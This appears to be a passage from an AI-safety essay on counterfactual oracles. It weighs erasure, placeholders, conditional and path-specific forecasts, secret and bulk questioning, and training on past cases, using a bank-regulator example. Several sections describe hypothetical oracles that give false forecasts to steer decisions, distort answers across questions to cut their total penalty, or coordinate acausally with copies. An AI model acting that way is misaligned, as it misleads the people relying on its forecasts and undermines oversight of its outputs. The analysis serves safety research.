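The regulator might prefer 4%, since it wants to know how the bank would do if left alone. But the 4% in the records is for typical banks, and regulators ask about banks that worry them, so the forecast for a weak bank would be too low. The operators couldn't detect either error by scoring the forecasts, because real users never see a blank screen.

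The planning world also becomes less realistic the longer it runs. In Holtman's example, the questions are about the world two time steps ahead. If people saw only blank screens for three months, they would conclude that the oracle was broken.

### Putting a simple predictor in its place

Hudson and Treutlein suggest a counterfactual in which a simpler oracle replaces the real one and gives a fixed set of probabilities. The real oracle then forecasts what would happen if people read the simple oracle's answer instead of its own. The calculation stops after one step because the simple oracle's answer doesn't depend on how anyone will react.

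The forecast depends on which placeholder the operators choose. The company that makes 6 undisturbed makes 4.2 + 0.6s if people read a placeholder of s. A placeholder of 0 gives a forecast of 4.2, and a placeholder of 10 gives 10.2. Only a placeholder of 3 gives the undisturbed profit of 6, and the operators would already need to know that profit to work out the right placeholder. Hudson and Treutlein think specifying a simple predictor could be quite easy, but they warn of a risk if the oracle can influence the choice.

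Operators could train this version on real episodes. In a randomly chosen one in a hundred, they would publish the placeholder and score the oracle's hidden answer against what followed. As in a placebo trial, they could tell everyone beforehand that some forecasts are placeholders without saying which, so readers would have little reason to distrust any particular forecast. An answer would always arrive, so nobody would face a long wait or a silence. People would still learn that the question had been asked, and those who suspected a placeholder would still do some guessing.

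A regulator who gets a placeholder may seize a healthy bank because of it, whereas one who gets a blank page knows that it has learned nothing. This risk limits the method to questions on which an occasional wrong answer does little harm.

### Making the forecast conditional on an action

People often ask for a forecast to help them choose between actions. They could ask for one forecast per action, such as the bank's chance of failing if the regulator takes it over and its chance if the regulator doesn't. As Hudson (2025) explains in *Joint Scoring Rules*, a prediction affects the outcome through people's reaction to it, so a forecast that takes the reaction as given no longer affects its own accuracy.

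Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, work out when conditional forecasts succeed. In one example, officials impose social distancing if a forecast puts the chance of many Covid cases above one half. Cases are always low with distancing and high without it. No single forecast can be right, because a forecast above one half leads to few cases and any other forecast leads to many. But a pair of forecasts that predicts many cases without distancing and few with it is right whatever the officials do.

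The pair works because the forecast affects cases only through the officials' decision. If the public also read it and stayed at home, part of its effect would bypass that decision. Boeken and colleagues prove that when you know only which things can influence which, a correct conditional forecast is certain to exist only if the action blocks every path from the forecast to the outcome.

Their theorem is about how the forecast influences events, but the question can also influence them without going through the action. Depositors who hear about the inquiry may withdraw money before the regulator decides. Even if the oracle's answer is hidden, its forecast for "we leave the bank alone" is still 9%. The regulator could instead ask for the chance of failure if depositors withdraw a twentieth of their money. The inquiry would affect that forecast much less, but the regulator would still have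 to find out how much money depositors will withdraw because of the inquiry.

If people read conditional forecasts and act on them, the predictor can also gain by steering their choice. Hudson uses the example of a hospital deciding whether to give extra care to patients who have a 90% chance of dying without it and a 20% chance with it. If the predictor reports both figures accurately, the hospital gives the care, and the predictor's expected squared-error penalty is 0.16. If it reports that the care would raise the risk above 90%, the hospital withholds the care, and the expected penalty for its accurate 90% forecast is 0.09. The false forecast is not penalized, because no patient gets the care that would expose it.

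Hudson proposes scoring two or more predictors against each other, so that whatever one gains the others lose. A predictor that steers the hospital towards a more predictable outcome then helps its rivals as much as itself. He proves that with this scoring the decision-maker chooses the action it truly prefers, assuming that all the predictors know the true probabilities. The scheme removes a reason to lie about actions but doesn't change the effects of asking.

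Decision-makers can check only the forecast for the action they took against real events. They could test the other forecasts by occasionally choosing at random, but Hudson points out that people often can't commit to taking sufficiently bad actions. For example, the regulator would have to take over some sound banks at random.

### Oracles whose answers nobody can ever read

In the comments on Hudson and Treutlein's post, one reader proposed that an oracle forecast a world in which nobody can ever read any oracle's predictions, as if a law of nature prevented it. People in that world would gain nothing by asking again, building a second oracle or running a private copy. They could still guess at an answer, but only by their own reasoning.

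The timing of the law determines whether news of the question remains. If the law has always held, nobody would bother to ask an oracle about the bank, and the bank's chance of failing is 4%. If it takes effect just after the regulator asks, word of the inquiry has already frightened some depositors. People would also discover that every oracle had become unreadable on the same day, which might alarm them more than the inquiry did.

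Operators can't create training episodes in which every oracle's answers are hidden, because no random device can hide them all. A shared random draw would come closest, but it would hide only the answers of oracles whose operators joined the scheme.

### Taking this oracle out of the world

An oracle could also forecast a world in which it doesn't exist. In that world, nobody hears that it was asked a question, waits for its reply or wonders why it is silent. The oracle can still use the question as evidence. If regulators tend to ask about weak banks, it can raise its forecast for this bank without adding the effect of frightened depositors. This forecast is very close to what the regulator wants to know.

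Hudson and Treutlein argue that such an oracle can still give self-fulfilling answers, even if it is the only oracle in the real world. Removing it leaves the demand for answers in place, because the people who would have consulted it still have the same problem and will look for another system to make the prediction. Being asked an important question is also strong evidence that people want an oracle to answer it. The oracle should therefore expect that, in a world without it, they would build another one and ask the same question.

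If the new oracle works the same way, it forecasts a world where it doesn't exist either and people build a third. Each oracle's forecast describes what happens after people read the next one's answer. The answers pass back along this chain until they reach a fixed point, which the original oracle reports.

The length of the chain depends on how quickly people can build an oracle. Suppose the question is about the company's profit a year from now and each oracle takes five months to build. People could finish one replacement after five months and, if that one didn't exist either, a second after ten. Nobody could finish a third within the year, so the second would forecast 6. As in the earlier chain of predictors, the first replacement would then forecast 7.8 and the original oracle 8.88. If the question were about profit three months from now, nobody could finish even one replacement in time,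 so the original would forecast 6.

The argument is therefore strongest for very important questions that take a long time to resolve. Few people would build an oracle just to learn next quarter's steel price, but they don't need to if they can ask an existing model.

Operators could test this kind of oracle on records from before it existed, since those describe a real world without it. But Hudson and Treutlein note that the oracle's predictions never affected the outcomes in those records. An oracle that had learned to forecast the real world, including the effects of its own answers, would do equally well on them. The test therefore can't show which world the oracle will describe once people start to act on its forecasts.

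### Ruling out every oracle

The chain can't start if nobody in the imagined world can build an oracle. Hudson and Treutlein conclude that only such a world prevents counterfactual oracles from reaching fixed points through one another. They also say that nobody knows how to train for it, because operators can't settle a random share of questions in a world where oracles are impossible.

Even defining this world is hard. Many existing systems make predictions, some of them self-fulfilling, and people can produce an asset bubble without any machine. Hudson and Treutlein think it isn't feasible to exclude every machine that predicts. Predictive ability comes in degrees, so any cut-off would probably remove some systems unnecessarily and leave others that still influence events.

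Another problem is that people can give a predictor observations to assume but can't directly stipulate facts about the world, according to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). A year of newspapers with no mention of advanced AI would make its existence less likely without ruling it out. Such strange observations may also lead to predictions about a strange world, such as one where a war or a worldwide ban prevented advanced AI, and either could change the price of steel.

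Hudson and Treutlein describe two ways to build the assumption into an oracle. One is to give the oracle false beliefs, so that it takes the imagined world for the real one. Its designers would have to remove every clue to the truth, and even knowing that machines can make predictions might let the oracle work it out. The other is to let the oracle know the truth but reward it for describing the imagined world. Nobody can observe the imagined world, so training might favour a version that is easy to predict over an accurate one.

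Even accurate forecasts from a world without AI would be of little use for some questions. In Hudson and Treutlein's example, people in that world might still do useful research on making AI safe, but they wouldn't produce good policies for delaying its deployment. A forecast of chip prices would leave out AI companies' purchases. A forecast of next week's rainfall would be fine, but an ordinary oracle could supply it because rain doesn't respond to forecasts.

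The reader who proposed unreadable oracles wanted to avoid these drawbacks. They thought a world where oracles exist but nobody reads them is more like ours than one where oracles can't exist, and that people there have no reason to build replacements. Another reader replied that people who got no answer from the first oracle would build one that worked. To prevent this, the assumption has to cover all oracles, which the second reader thought would need something like a logical counterfactual, a supposition that contradicts logic and not just the facts. An example is supposing that a program prints something other than what its code makes it print. There is no agreed method for working out what follows from such a supposition.

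The first reader answered that a law of nature would be enough. That meets the objection about replacements, since a world with different physical laws involves no contradiction. The claim that that world is closer to ours is weaker. If the law has always held, companies would have had little reason to spend money on oracles, so the world would look much like one without them. If it takes effect today, the past matches ours, but the forecast has to include the shock of losing every oracle at once.

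### The proposals compared

Operators can train an oracle directly on a counterfactual only if they can sometimes make it happen. They can replace the oracle's answer with a blank page or a placeholder, but each of those episodes still begins when somebody asks a question, so people can still learn that it was asked. The proposals that could prevent this describe worlds that operators can't create.

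| Proposal | What it changes | Influence that remains | Can real episodes train or check it? | Distance from our world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure, for comparison | A device hides the answer | News, waiting, guesses, reaction to silence | Yes | Very small |
| Blank page | Users get an empty page | News, guesses, reaction to the blank | Yes | Very small |
| Holtman's planning world | People in the model see blank screens | News, guesses, reaction to the blank | Not directly | Small at first, larger over time |
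| Simple predictor | People read a placeholder | News, some guesses, effect of the placeholder | Yes, at the cost of some misleading forecasts | Small |
| Conditional on an action | The forecast takes the action as given | Anything that bypasses the action | Only for the action taken | Small for actions people might take |
| Unreadable oracles | Nobody can read any oracle's answer | Guesses, plus news and shock if the change comes after the question | No; a shared erasure comes closest | Large |
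| This oracle doesn't exist | People never had this oracle | Effects of consulting a substitute | Partly, on records from before it existed | Small unless people build a substitute |
| No oracle can exist | Nobody can build one | Effects of human forecasts and weaker systems | No | Largest |

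## Can the influence be removed while the oracle is still consulted?

The proposals compared so far seem to force a choice between a counterfactual that operators can train on and one that is free of the question's effects. Written out as an argument, the dilemma is:

1. Every counterfactual that an oracle could describe either includes the consultation or leaves it out.
2. If it includes the consultation, it also includes everything the consultation causes, such as alarmed depositors.
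3. If it leaves the consultation out, it describes a world in which nobody used the oracle.
4. So no counterfactual describes a consulted oracle without the effects of consulting it.

For the bank in the earlier example, the choice is between a 9% chance of failure, which includes the effect of alarm over the regulator's question, and a 4% chance if the regulator had never asked. The consultation consists of the oracle's computation, the decision to ask, and other people's knowledge that somebody asked. A counterfactual can include some of these without the others, but the argument treats them as a single thing.

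### Taking the consultation apart

Once the device has erased the answer, little remains of the oracle's computation except an electricity bill and a log entry, and depositors don't react to either. The decision to ask can matter more, because it may change how the regulator behaves. The regulator might, for example, postpone an inspection until the forecast arrives. In the bank example, all five extra percentage points come from other people knowing that the regulator asked.

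The oracle must receive the question to compute an answer, but depositors don't have to know that it was asked. The second premise is therefore false as a general claim, because a counterfactual can include a consultation that no outsider knows about.

The third premise is true, but it is less of a problem than it seems. An oracle running in our world can describe a world where nobody switched it on, just as it can describe one where the bank never opened. However, the operators can no longer score that description against real events.

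### Asked for the oracle, unasked for everyone else

A path-specific counterfactual makes use of this gap. It changes a cause along some of its routes to the outcome and leaves the other routes as they were. For the bank, the oracle receives the regulator's question while everyone outside the regulator behaves as if nobody had asked. Let Q be the question, C the oracle's computation, A the regulator's own conduct, K what other people know and believe, and Y whether the bank fails. With the answer erased, the arrows are:

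- Q → C: the oracle computes an answer, which goes no further.
- Q → A → Y: asking changes what the regulator does, which affects the bank.
- Q → K → Y: asking changes what other people believe, which affects the bank.

Let K₁ be what other people believe if the regulator asks, and K₀ what they would believe if it didn't. Then Y(1, K₁) is the outcome in condition E, when somebody asks and the device erases the answer, and Y(0, K₀) is the outcome in condition N, when nobody asks. The path-specific counterfactual is the mixed case Y(1, K₀). It divides the residual influence into two parts:

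Y(1, K₁) − Y(0, K₀) = [Y(1, K₁) − Y(1, K₀)] + [Y(1, K₀) − Y(0, K₀)].

The first bracket is the effect of other people's knowledge, and the second is the effect of everything else about asking. In the bank example, the first is 5 percentage points and the second is 0, so the path-specific forecast is 4%.

*Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) defines such counterfactuals for any causal graph. The researcher picks which arrows transmit a change. Every other arrow carries the value it would have carried without the change.

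Armstrong has suggested something similar for AI systems that act. The designers choose a default action and label some routes of influence as banned. The system then picks the action that would score best if everything on the banned routes happened as it would after the default action. His counterfactual oracle is the special case in which the banned route is people reading the answer.

Applied to the question instead of the answer, with K on the banned route, his formula gives the forecast as

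the sum over k of P(K = k | nobody asks) × P(failure | K = k, somebody asks).

Suppose that when nobody asks, a false rumour of an inquiry still reaches the depositors of one bank in ten. Those banks fail 8.5% of the time and the rest 3.5%, so the average failure rate is 4%. If asking affects a bank only through what outsiders believe, the formula also gives 4%, because it keeps false rumours at their usual rate. An oracle that assumed nobody believed in any inquiry would predict 3.5%, which is too low for a bank nobody asked about.

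Armstrong adds the condition that whatever can happen on the banned route after the default action must also be possible after any other action. Here, there must be some occasions when the regulator asked and outsiders heard nothing. If every question is public, there are no such occasions to learn from. Even if there are some, the comparison can mislead, because questions might leak more often from troubled banks. The banks whose depositors heard nothing would then be healthier than the rest, and the forecast for a troubled bank would be too low.

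In an online discussion of the counterfactual oracle, one participant proposed using a natural direct effect, which is the effect a change has on an outcome when everything between the two stays as it would have been without the change. The system would be trained to maximise the direct effect of its prediction on its score, with a null prediction as the default and the world held in the state that would follow from that default. This removes the content effect without any erasure at run time, but the null prediction still comes after the question. For the bank, the result would be the 7% that follows a blank page, provided that nobody infers anything from the blank. The result would be 4% only if the default were that nobody asked the question.

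### When no experiment can supply the answer

Some path-specific counterfactuals are well defined but impossible to estimate. Avin and colleagues illustrate this with AZT, an AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics. A researcher might want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. Pneumonia affects survival both directly and by prompting doctors to prescribe antibiotics, so the counterfactual requires a patient whose lungs are as they would be with AZT but whose antibiotics are as they would be without it.

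Avin and colleagues call pneumonia in this example a recanting witness, after a witness who changes their story. They prove that when a graph contains one, even a complete set of controlled experiments can't determine the path-specific effect. Experiments can determine it if the graph has no recanting witness and no hidden factor influences two of the variables. The same question about painkillers can be answered, because headaches affect survival only through the painkillers.

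A consultation can contain a recanting witness too. Suppose the oracle needs fresh accounts from a bank, and requesting them changes what the bank's managers do. Of 300 banks, 200 would sell assets this month without a request, and 100 would with one. Depositors panic when they see their bank selling assets, but the sale gives the bank enough cash to pay them all. A bank fails only if its depositors panic and it hasn't sold, so in practice none fail.

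Now suppose the managers respond to the request while depositors see what they would have seen without it. The banks that fail are those that would have sold without a request but don't sell with one. Two different stories fit the same totals:

| | The request reverses every bank's decision | The request only stops some sales |
|---|---|---|
| Banks that sell without a request | 200 | 200 |
| Banks that sell with a request | 100 | 100 |
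| Banks that sell only without a request | 200 | 100 |

The path-specific answer is 200 failures in one story and 100 in the other. An experiment can either send a bank the request or withhold it, but can't show what the same bank would have done in both cases. The example follows a proof by Avin and colleagues, who construct two models with the same results in every experiment but different path-specific effects.

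*Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) restates the condition in a form that designers could check on a diagram. Each arrow leaving the cause may carry only one value. This case fails the check because the arrow from the question to the request for accounts would have to carry "asked" for the managers and "not asked" for the depositors. Statisticians can still estimate some path-specific effects when a recanting witness exists, but according to *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026), the existing methods fail if any part of the witness is unobserved.

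Longer forecasts are more likely to run into the problem. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes training agents on path-specific effects so that they have no incentive to manipulate a "delicate" part of the world, such as users' preferences. The paper finds that experiments can't identify these effects beyond a single time step, because the state of the world after one step influences both the delicate part and everything else later. For example, if asking the oracle changes how much cash a bank has on Monday, that amount affects both the bank's ability to pay on Tuesday and what depositors think of it.

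Farquhar and colleagues suggest approximating what the delicate part would have done. For the bank, an oracle could simulate depositors' beliefs in a world without the question, assume the beliefs drift at their usual rate, or freeze them as they were on the morning of the question. Freezing them is simple and probably adequate for a forecast about tomorrow. A three-month forecast with frozen beliefs would miss the effect of a scandal in the second week that would have frightened depositors anyway.

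### Splitting the question into parts

The statisticians James Robins and Thomas Richardson proposed a more practical approach, now known as separable effects. The researcher splits the treatment into components that an experimenter could, at least in principle, give separately, rather than imagining one treatment with two values at once. The mixed case then becomes an ordinary experimental condition.

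*Distinguishing immunological and behavioral effects of vaccination* (Stensrud, Nevo and Obolski, 2023) applies this idea to vaccines. A vaccine protects people biologically, but those who know they have had it may also take more risks. Outside a trial, people who get the vaccine also know they got it. The paper describes a four-arm trial that separates the two effects. People are randomly assigned to the vaccine or a placebo and, independently, to a message saying they received one or the other, so some messages are false. Researchers have used this design to study nicotine, alcohol and caffeine. Using it for vaccines would be ethically problematic, because people might take risks after believing a false message.

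Giving the oracle the question corresponds to the injection, and telling the public corresponds to the message. If the regulator can give the oracle the question without telling the public, Y(1, K₀) describes something that can happen. The request for accounts is no longer an obstacle if the bank's managers can receive it in confidence and their response doesn't show, but it remains one if they react by selling assets where depositors can see.

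### The person who asks

Heitzig objects to counterfactual questions partly because askers know from the start that they will read the answer. Erasure partly addresses this objection, since people who ask a counterfactual oracle know they might never see the answer. But they always know that they asked, and no counterfactual can remove that knowledge.

How much this matters depends on whose behaviour decides the outcome. Suppose the regulator postpones an inspection while it waits for the forecast, and the delay adds one percentage point to the bank's chance of failing. The path-specific forecast is then 5%, because the delay comes from the regulator's own conduct, not outsiders' beliefs. The regulator could avoid the delay by keeping to its inspection timetable, or by having a separate office question the oracle without telling the inspectors what it asked.

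That remedy isn't available for questions about the asker's own conduct, so the dilemma remains. If a student asks whether she will finish her thesis by June, the question may prompt her to make a plan or to worry, and she can't hide it from herself. A friend could secretly ask on her behalf, but then she hasn't consulted the oracle.

### People who expect questions

Setting everyone to "no question asked" removes the effects of one question, but people still know that the regulator owns an oracle and sometimes uses it. They can guess how it would rate their bank on any day, and they may suspect that a question was asked when none was.

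Suppose a regulator secretly asks the oracle about the 50 most worrying of its 1,000 banks each month, and depositors know this but don't know which banks it asks about. Without further information, they should think there is a 5% chance that their bank is among them. If a known inquiry adds five percentage points to a bank's chance of failing, and depositors react in proportion to their suspicion, each bank's chance rises by 0.25 points. Across 1,000 banks that makes 2.5 extra failures on average, the same number as if the regulator had asked openly about the 50, so on these assumptions secrecy spreads the harm across more banks without reducing it.

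The assumptions are probably too pessimistic. Many people ignore a 5% chance, and depositors already know that regulators worry about some banks, with or without an oracle. But any standing suspicion is part of K₀, so it is present in both the path-specific forecast and condition N, and comparing the two would show no residual influence. To find the influence of the practice as a whole, researchers would have to compare a country that has an oracle with one that doesn't, and they would again face the difficulties of describing worlds without oracles.

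### A correct answer about a world that didn't happen

If the regulator asks openly, real depositors hear about it and the bank's real chance of failing is 9%, whatever the oracle was told to assume. The 4% forecast is right for deciding whether the bank is sound enough to keep its independence, but it would mislead a deposit insurer, which would set aside money for 40 failures among 1,000 such banks and face 90, or 120 if people read the forecasts. The regulator and the insurer need different counterfactuals, even though both might ask, "Will this bank fail?"

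Path-specific scoring changes what a system optimizes for, but the system's outputs can still influence the world. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' simulations, a program recommends articles, and users become more interested in the topics they see. When the program was scored as if it had no effect on users' preferences, those preferences drifted more slowly but didn't stop drifting. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

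Training also discourages the 4% forecast, because 9% scores better if every scored question is public. The operators need either a trustworthy model of how depositors behave when they hear nothing, or real occasions when this happens.

### Asking in secret

The simplest way to create such occasions is to keep the question secret. If outsiders don't hear of it, they can't take it as a sign of trouble, wait for the reply, react to an erasure or guess at the answer. They may still act on existing guesses about how the oracle rates banks, and the question can still affect events through the regulator's own conduct.

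Operators could also use secrecy to train the oracle for public questions. Before each question, a random draw would decide whether to announce it or keep it secret. The oracle would earn a reward only if the question was secret and the device then erased the answer. Its best forecast for the bank would be 4%, and it would give the same forecast when the regulator asked openly, as long as it couldn't tell the two cases apart. This design is fully trainable and keeps the alarm out of the oracle's target while the oracle is still consulted, so it is a counterexample to the dilemma.

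The proviso is hard to meet because an oracle that reads the news might learn that a question was public. It would then have no reason to answer accurately, since it is never rewarded for answering public questions. The operators would have to cut off its news before the announcement, which would make it less accurate on any question where the latest news matters.

Secrets also leak, as Northern Rock's request to the Bank of England did. If a fifth of secret questions became public and depositors reacted as they do to open ones, the bank's chance of failing would be 5%. But a leaked secret might frighten people more than an open inquiry. If it raised the chance of failure by ten percentage points instead of five, secrecy would do more harm than openness once over half the questions leaked. Even without a leak, depositors will work out that the regulator has been asking the oracle about banks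 after it has taken over several without any visible reason.

### Asking about everything

A regulator can hide its real question among random ones. The online discussion *the observer effect for belief measurement* considers an oracle that treats each question as evidence. One commenter suggested mixing the real question with a thousand random ones. If 99.9% of questions come from a random generator, being asked any particular one gives the oracle almost no information. The original poster replied that this might fail if the oracle is clever enough to work out which question is real, and that it takes a thousand queries to get one answer.

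The same method works on depositors. If the regulator asks about its 50 worrying banks and 450 others chosen at random, a question about a given bank has only a 10% chance of reflecting a real worry. If the regulator asks the same question about all 1,000 banks every month on a fixed schedule, depositors learn nothing from the fact that it asked about a particular bank. The schedule also means that the decision to ask no longer depends on what anybody suspects.

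Automatic asking in public is less effective against the other routes. Depositors know that a forecast for their bank exists, so they can guess what it will be and wait for it, as investors do with a scheduled interest-rate decision. They will also notice if their bank is missing from the published list. In the bank example, removing the news of the question removes two of the five percentage points, which leaves a 7% chance of failure. A regulator that ran the timetable in secret would close these routes too, and a leak would do less harm because it would reveal only that the regulator asks about every bank.

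Bulk asking also produces useful training data. With 1,000 questions a month and one answer in a hundred erased, the operators collect ten scored answers a month, and would have 380 after 38 months. But a question about a bank is no longer evidence that the regulator has suspicions about it. If the oracle needs that information, somebody has to add the inspectors' reasons for concern to its confidential data.

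### Asking about the past

Operators could train the oracle on old cases with known outcomes, giving it only the information available at the time. Nothing a regulator asks today, for example, can change what a bank did last year. Everitt and colleagues point out that a system trained on outcomes its answers couldn't affect keeps answering as if its answers had no effect, even once it is in use. In cases from before the oracle existed, the question couldn't have affected the outcome either, because nobody had asked it.

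The best cases would come from confidential files that record which banks worried inspectors without depositors knowing. A random sample of old banks would teach the oracle only how typical banks fare. The operators also have to keep later documents out of the oracle's training data, or it will learn to recall how each case ended.

Past training data doesn't determine which world the oracle describes once people start using it. The predictor proposed by Bengio and colleagues is meant to be what they call consequence-invariant. Roughly, if two possible outcomes of its predictions were swapped and all else stayed equal, it would not tend to favour either. This rules out favouring quiet months over bank runs. But a predictor can meet this condition whether or not its forecasts include the depositors' alarm, and even if it gives the same figure for every bank.

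The regulator can sometimes ask about the past instead. In mid-July it could ask whether the bank was solvent on 30 June, which nobody may know until the auditors finish. Asking can frighten depositors in July, but it can't change whether the bank was solvent in June, so the question can't affect its own answer. The answer is of limited use, though, because a bank that was solvent in June can still fail in August.

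### Adding a secret condition to the test

To test whether secrecy works, a fourth condition, S, could be added to N, E and R, in which somebody asks secretly and the device erases the answer. As before, the regulator would draw lots among the banks it already wants to ask about. S − N would measure the effect of asking when other people don't know about it, and E − S would measure the effect of their knowing.

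This test doesn't require anyone to lie. Applying the full four-arm vaccine design here would mean announcing inquiries that never took place, which could start a run on a sound bank. *Using NonTargeted HPV Infections in Studies with Risk Compensation* (2026) describes a simpler vaccine trial in which some people know they are getting the vaccine and others get it without being told which treatment they received. Comparing the two groups gives the behavioural effect of the vaccine without any false messages. Conditions E and S play the roles of these two groups in this test.

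The chance of failure in each condition could look like this:

| Condition | Only outsiders' knowledge matters | The regulator also postpones inspections | A fifth of secret questions leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| N: nobody asks | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| S: asked secretly, answer erased | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| E: asked openly, answer erased | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| R: asked openly, answer read | 12% | 12% | 12% |

Failure rates alone can't distinguish a leak from a postponed inspection. Stensrud and colleagues recommend asking trial participants which treatment they believe they received, because they may have guessed it from a side effect such as a sore arm. The regulator could likewise ask depositors whether they had suspected an inquiry. If more of them did in condition S than in N, the secret leaked. The regulator would have to ask after the month was over, because asking earlier could start a rumour of an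 inquiry.

The lottery is needed because people may suspect an inquiry after noticing real trouble at their bank, which would bias a simple comparison between depositors who suspected one and those who didn't. Stensrud and colleagues' method for using beliefs in this way requires measuring everything that influences both the belief and the outcome.

Telling a 5% failure rate from a 4% one would take about 6,700 banks per condition, compared with 380 to tell 9% from 4%. No regulator is likely to be worried about 6,700 banks. Daily withdrawals would be a more practical measure than failures, because every bank has some and frightened depositors take money out long before a bank closes.

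## Is the remaining influence a danger, or only a source of error?

Suppose a regulator's question raises a bank's chance of failing from 4% to 9% even when the device erases the answer. This influence could lead to three kinds of harm. The oracle might choose its answers to steer events. The regulator might get a wrong forecast, for example if it takes the 9% as a measure of the bank's health and seizes a sound bank. Asking also does damage by itself, however honest the oracle is. Among 1,000 such banks, about 50 more would fail than if nobody had asked. A safeguard against one of these harms may not prevent the others.

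### Influence that the oracle can't use

The remaining influence is arguably harmless because it stays the same whatever the oracle answers. On an erased occasion, the bank has a 9% chance of failing whether the oracle wrote 2%, 9% or 90%. Depositors' alarm affects which forecast is best, but the oracle can't improve its score by changing that alarm, just as a weather forecaster can't improve hers by changing the weather.

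Everitt and colleagues' diagrams leave out the arrow from the question to the world. Adding it doesn't give the oracle an incentive to influence events, because the user chooses the question and the oracle chooses only the answer.

The argument assumes that the oracle behaves as if it were maximising the reward it received in training. Everitt and colleagues call this reward "a kind of fiction" after training, but use it because they think it predicts behaviour well. If training produced a system that scored well for some other reason, the diagram wouldn't describe its incentives.

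The oracle must also treat each question separately. Armstrong and O'Rourke discuss this for another design, the low-bandwidth oracle, which can only pick from a short list of answers that its operators consider safe. If its reward covered several questions, it might give answers that are safe one at a time but dangerous in combination. Two separate oracles could also do this. If each can send any of 32 messages, together they can send 1,024 combinations, and checking the 32 messages individually doesn't show that all the combinations are safe.

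Armstrong and O'Rourke let a counterfactual oracle add up its scores on several questions, as long as a single erasure hides all the answers. Nobody reads any of those answers when the oracle is scored, so one answer can't affect the outcome of another. With separate erasures, people may read today's answer before the oracle is scored on tomorrow's.

### When later questions count

An oracle is myopic if it chooses each answer only for that answer's own score. Hudson and Treutlein describe two ways an oracle might fail to be myopic. An oracle that maximises its total accuracy benefits from a rapid stream of easy questions, while one that minimises its total error benefits from getting few questions, preferably easy ones. Either oracle could distort its forecasts to get the questions it prefers, even though each forecast is supposed to be about a world in which nobody reads it.

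Suppose the regulator asks about the same bank once a month for four months, and nationalises it if it reads a forecast of 50% or more. The bank can't fail once nationalised, but until then it has a 9% chance of failing each month. The device erases one answer in a hundred, and only erased answers count towards the oracle's squared-error penalty.

If the oracle always reports 9%, its expected penalty is 0.0819 for each erased answer. The device erases 1 answer in 100, so the expected total over the four months is about 0.0033. If the oracle reports 50% in the first month, the expected penalty for that answer rises to 0.25 if the device erases it. But 99 times in 100 the regulator reads the forecast and nationalises the bank, and the oracle can then correctly report 0% for the other three months. Its expected total penalty falls to about 0.0025. A myopic oracle would report 9%, because it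 ignores the reduction in later penalties.

An oracle that takes later questions into account can also use the remaining influence. People choose their next questions partly based on the answers they have read, so the oracle could affect which banks the regulator asks about, and therefore which banks suffer the resulting alarm.

Hudson and Treutlein think it plausible that training produces myopic oracles by default, but they know of no way to guarantee this or test for it. If the answers in the training data never affected later questions, myopic and non-myopic oracles would score equally well, so training would not favour either.

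Training on erased answers may help, because each update uses only the score for one answer and gives no credit for making later questions easier. Operators could undo this protection if they tried several versions of the oracle for a year and kept the one with the lowest total error, because that version might have made its own questions easier.

An oracle might also use later answers to make its earlier forecasts come true. If the device erased a forecast last week and the outcome is still open, an answer that people read this week could push events towards that forecast. Hudson and Treutlein point out that historical training data contain no such opportunities, so an oracle that performs well on them could still behave this way.

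### When an answer is evidence about other answers

The equation behind erasure, E(F|E,o) = E(F|E), holds for the hidden answer's causal effects, but it can fail when the answer is evidence about things it doesn't cause.

Suppose two companies run identical copies of an oracle and ask each for the probability of a bank run. When one company's device erases its answer, depositors nearly always read the other's. Copies with the same information give the same answer, so if the erased answer is 90%, depositors are almost certainly reading 90% from the other copy.

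A causal oracle considers only the effects of its own answer. It treats the other copy's answer as fixed and forecasts what will follow from that answer. An acausal oracle also considers what its answer reveals about the other copy's, so it compares a world in which both copies report 10% with one in which both report 90%.

The acausal oracle's scores are nearly the same as if everyone read its forecast. In the newspaper example, it would therefore predict a certain run, which earns the highest score and is the worst forecast for the bank. Erasure gives almost no protection here, even though nobody reads the scored answer. The same can happen with a single oracle if depositors are good at guessing its forecasts, because its choice of answer is also evidence of what they guessed.

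Acausal reasoning can undermine myopia too. Suppose today's question will take three months to resolve, and people will ask the same model hundreds of other questions in the meantime. A myopic causal oracle gains nothing by distorting today's answer to help with the others, but an acausal one might do so, because its choice to help is evidence that the model will also help with today's question when it answers the later ones. Hudson and Treutlein think this is especially likely if the oracle expects more questions before today's resolves.

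One hope is that training will produce causal oracles by default. But a capable acausal oracle would behave like a causal one on the training examples, so we couldn't tell the two apart by their performance in training.

Hudson and Treutlein call an oracle consequence-blind if it ignores every causal or acausal connection between its answer and the world. They argue that a counterfactual makes an oracle safer only to the extent that it makes the oracle consequence-blind. Describing an imaginary world doesn't by itself make an oracle consequence-blind. A person who is asked whether Harry Potter could beat Superman is describing a fictional fight, but may still choose the answer that will impress their friends.

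There is some reason to hope for consequence-blind oracles. An honest oracle only has to estimate the probabilities, while one that maximises its score must also work out which report would score highest. Both policies give the same reports in training, so Hudson and Treutlein suggest that training may produce the simpler one. If forecasts of 80% and 30% would each prove accurate once made, a score-maximiser would choose 80% because more certain outcomes earn higher scores, but an honest reporter would have no preference.

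This is a guess about what training tends to produce. Consequence-blindness would also address only steering, so a consequence-blind oracle could still report 9% for the bank.

### Keeping consequences out of training

Bengio and colleagues try to prevent steering by controlling how the system learns. Their design, called Scientist AI, has a predictor that estimates probabilities and a scaffold, which is ordinary program code that decides what to release. Training pushes the predictor towards the probabilities that an ideal Bayesian reasoner would assign, given a fixed dataset and a broad set of starting assumptions.

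The predictor treats the release of a forecast as an intervention, an event that somebody causes from outside. For example, it can estimate how likely the bank is to fail if the scaffold releases a forecast of 9%. When it assumes this release, it may change its estimates about the future but not about the past, because the release can frighten depositors next week but isn't evidence about last year's accounts.

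Training may not reward, penalise or rank a predictor for the effects of its released answers. This also applies to choosing between versions, so operators can't keep whichever one had the lowest error in use. A later model can still be trained on the observed consequences as ordinary facts. It can learn, for example, that banks failed after an inquiry, but nobody may select it for causing or preventing such failures.

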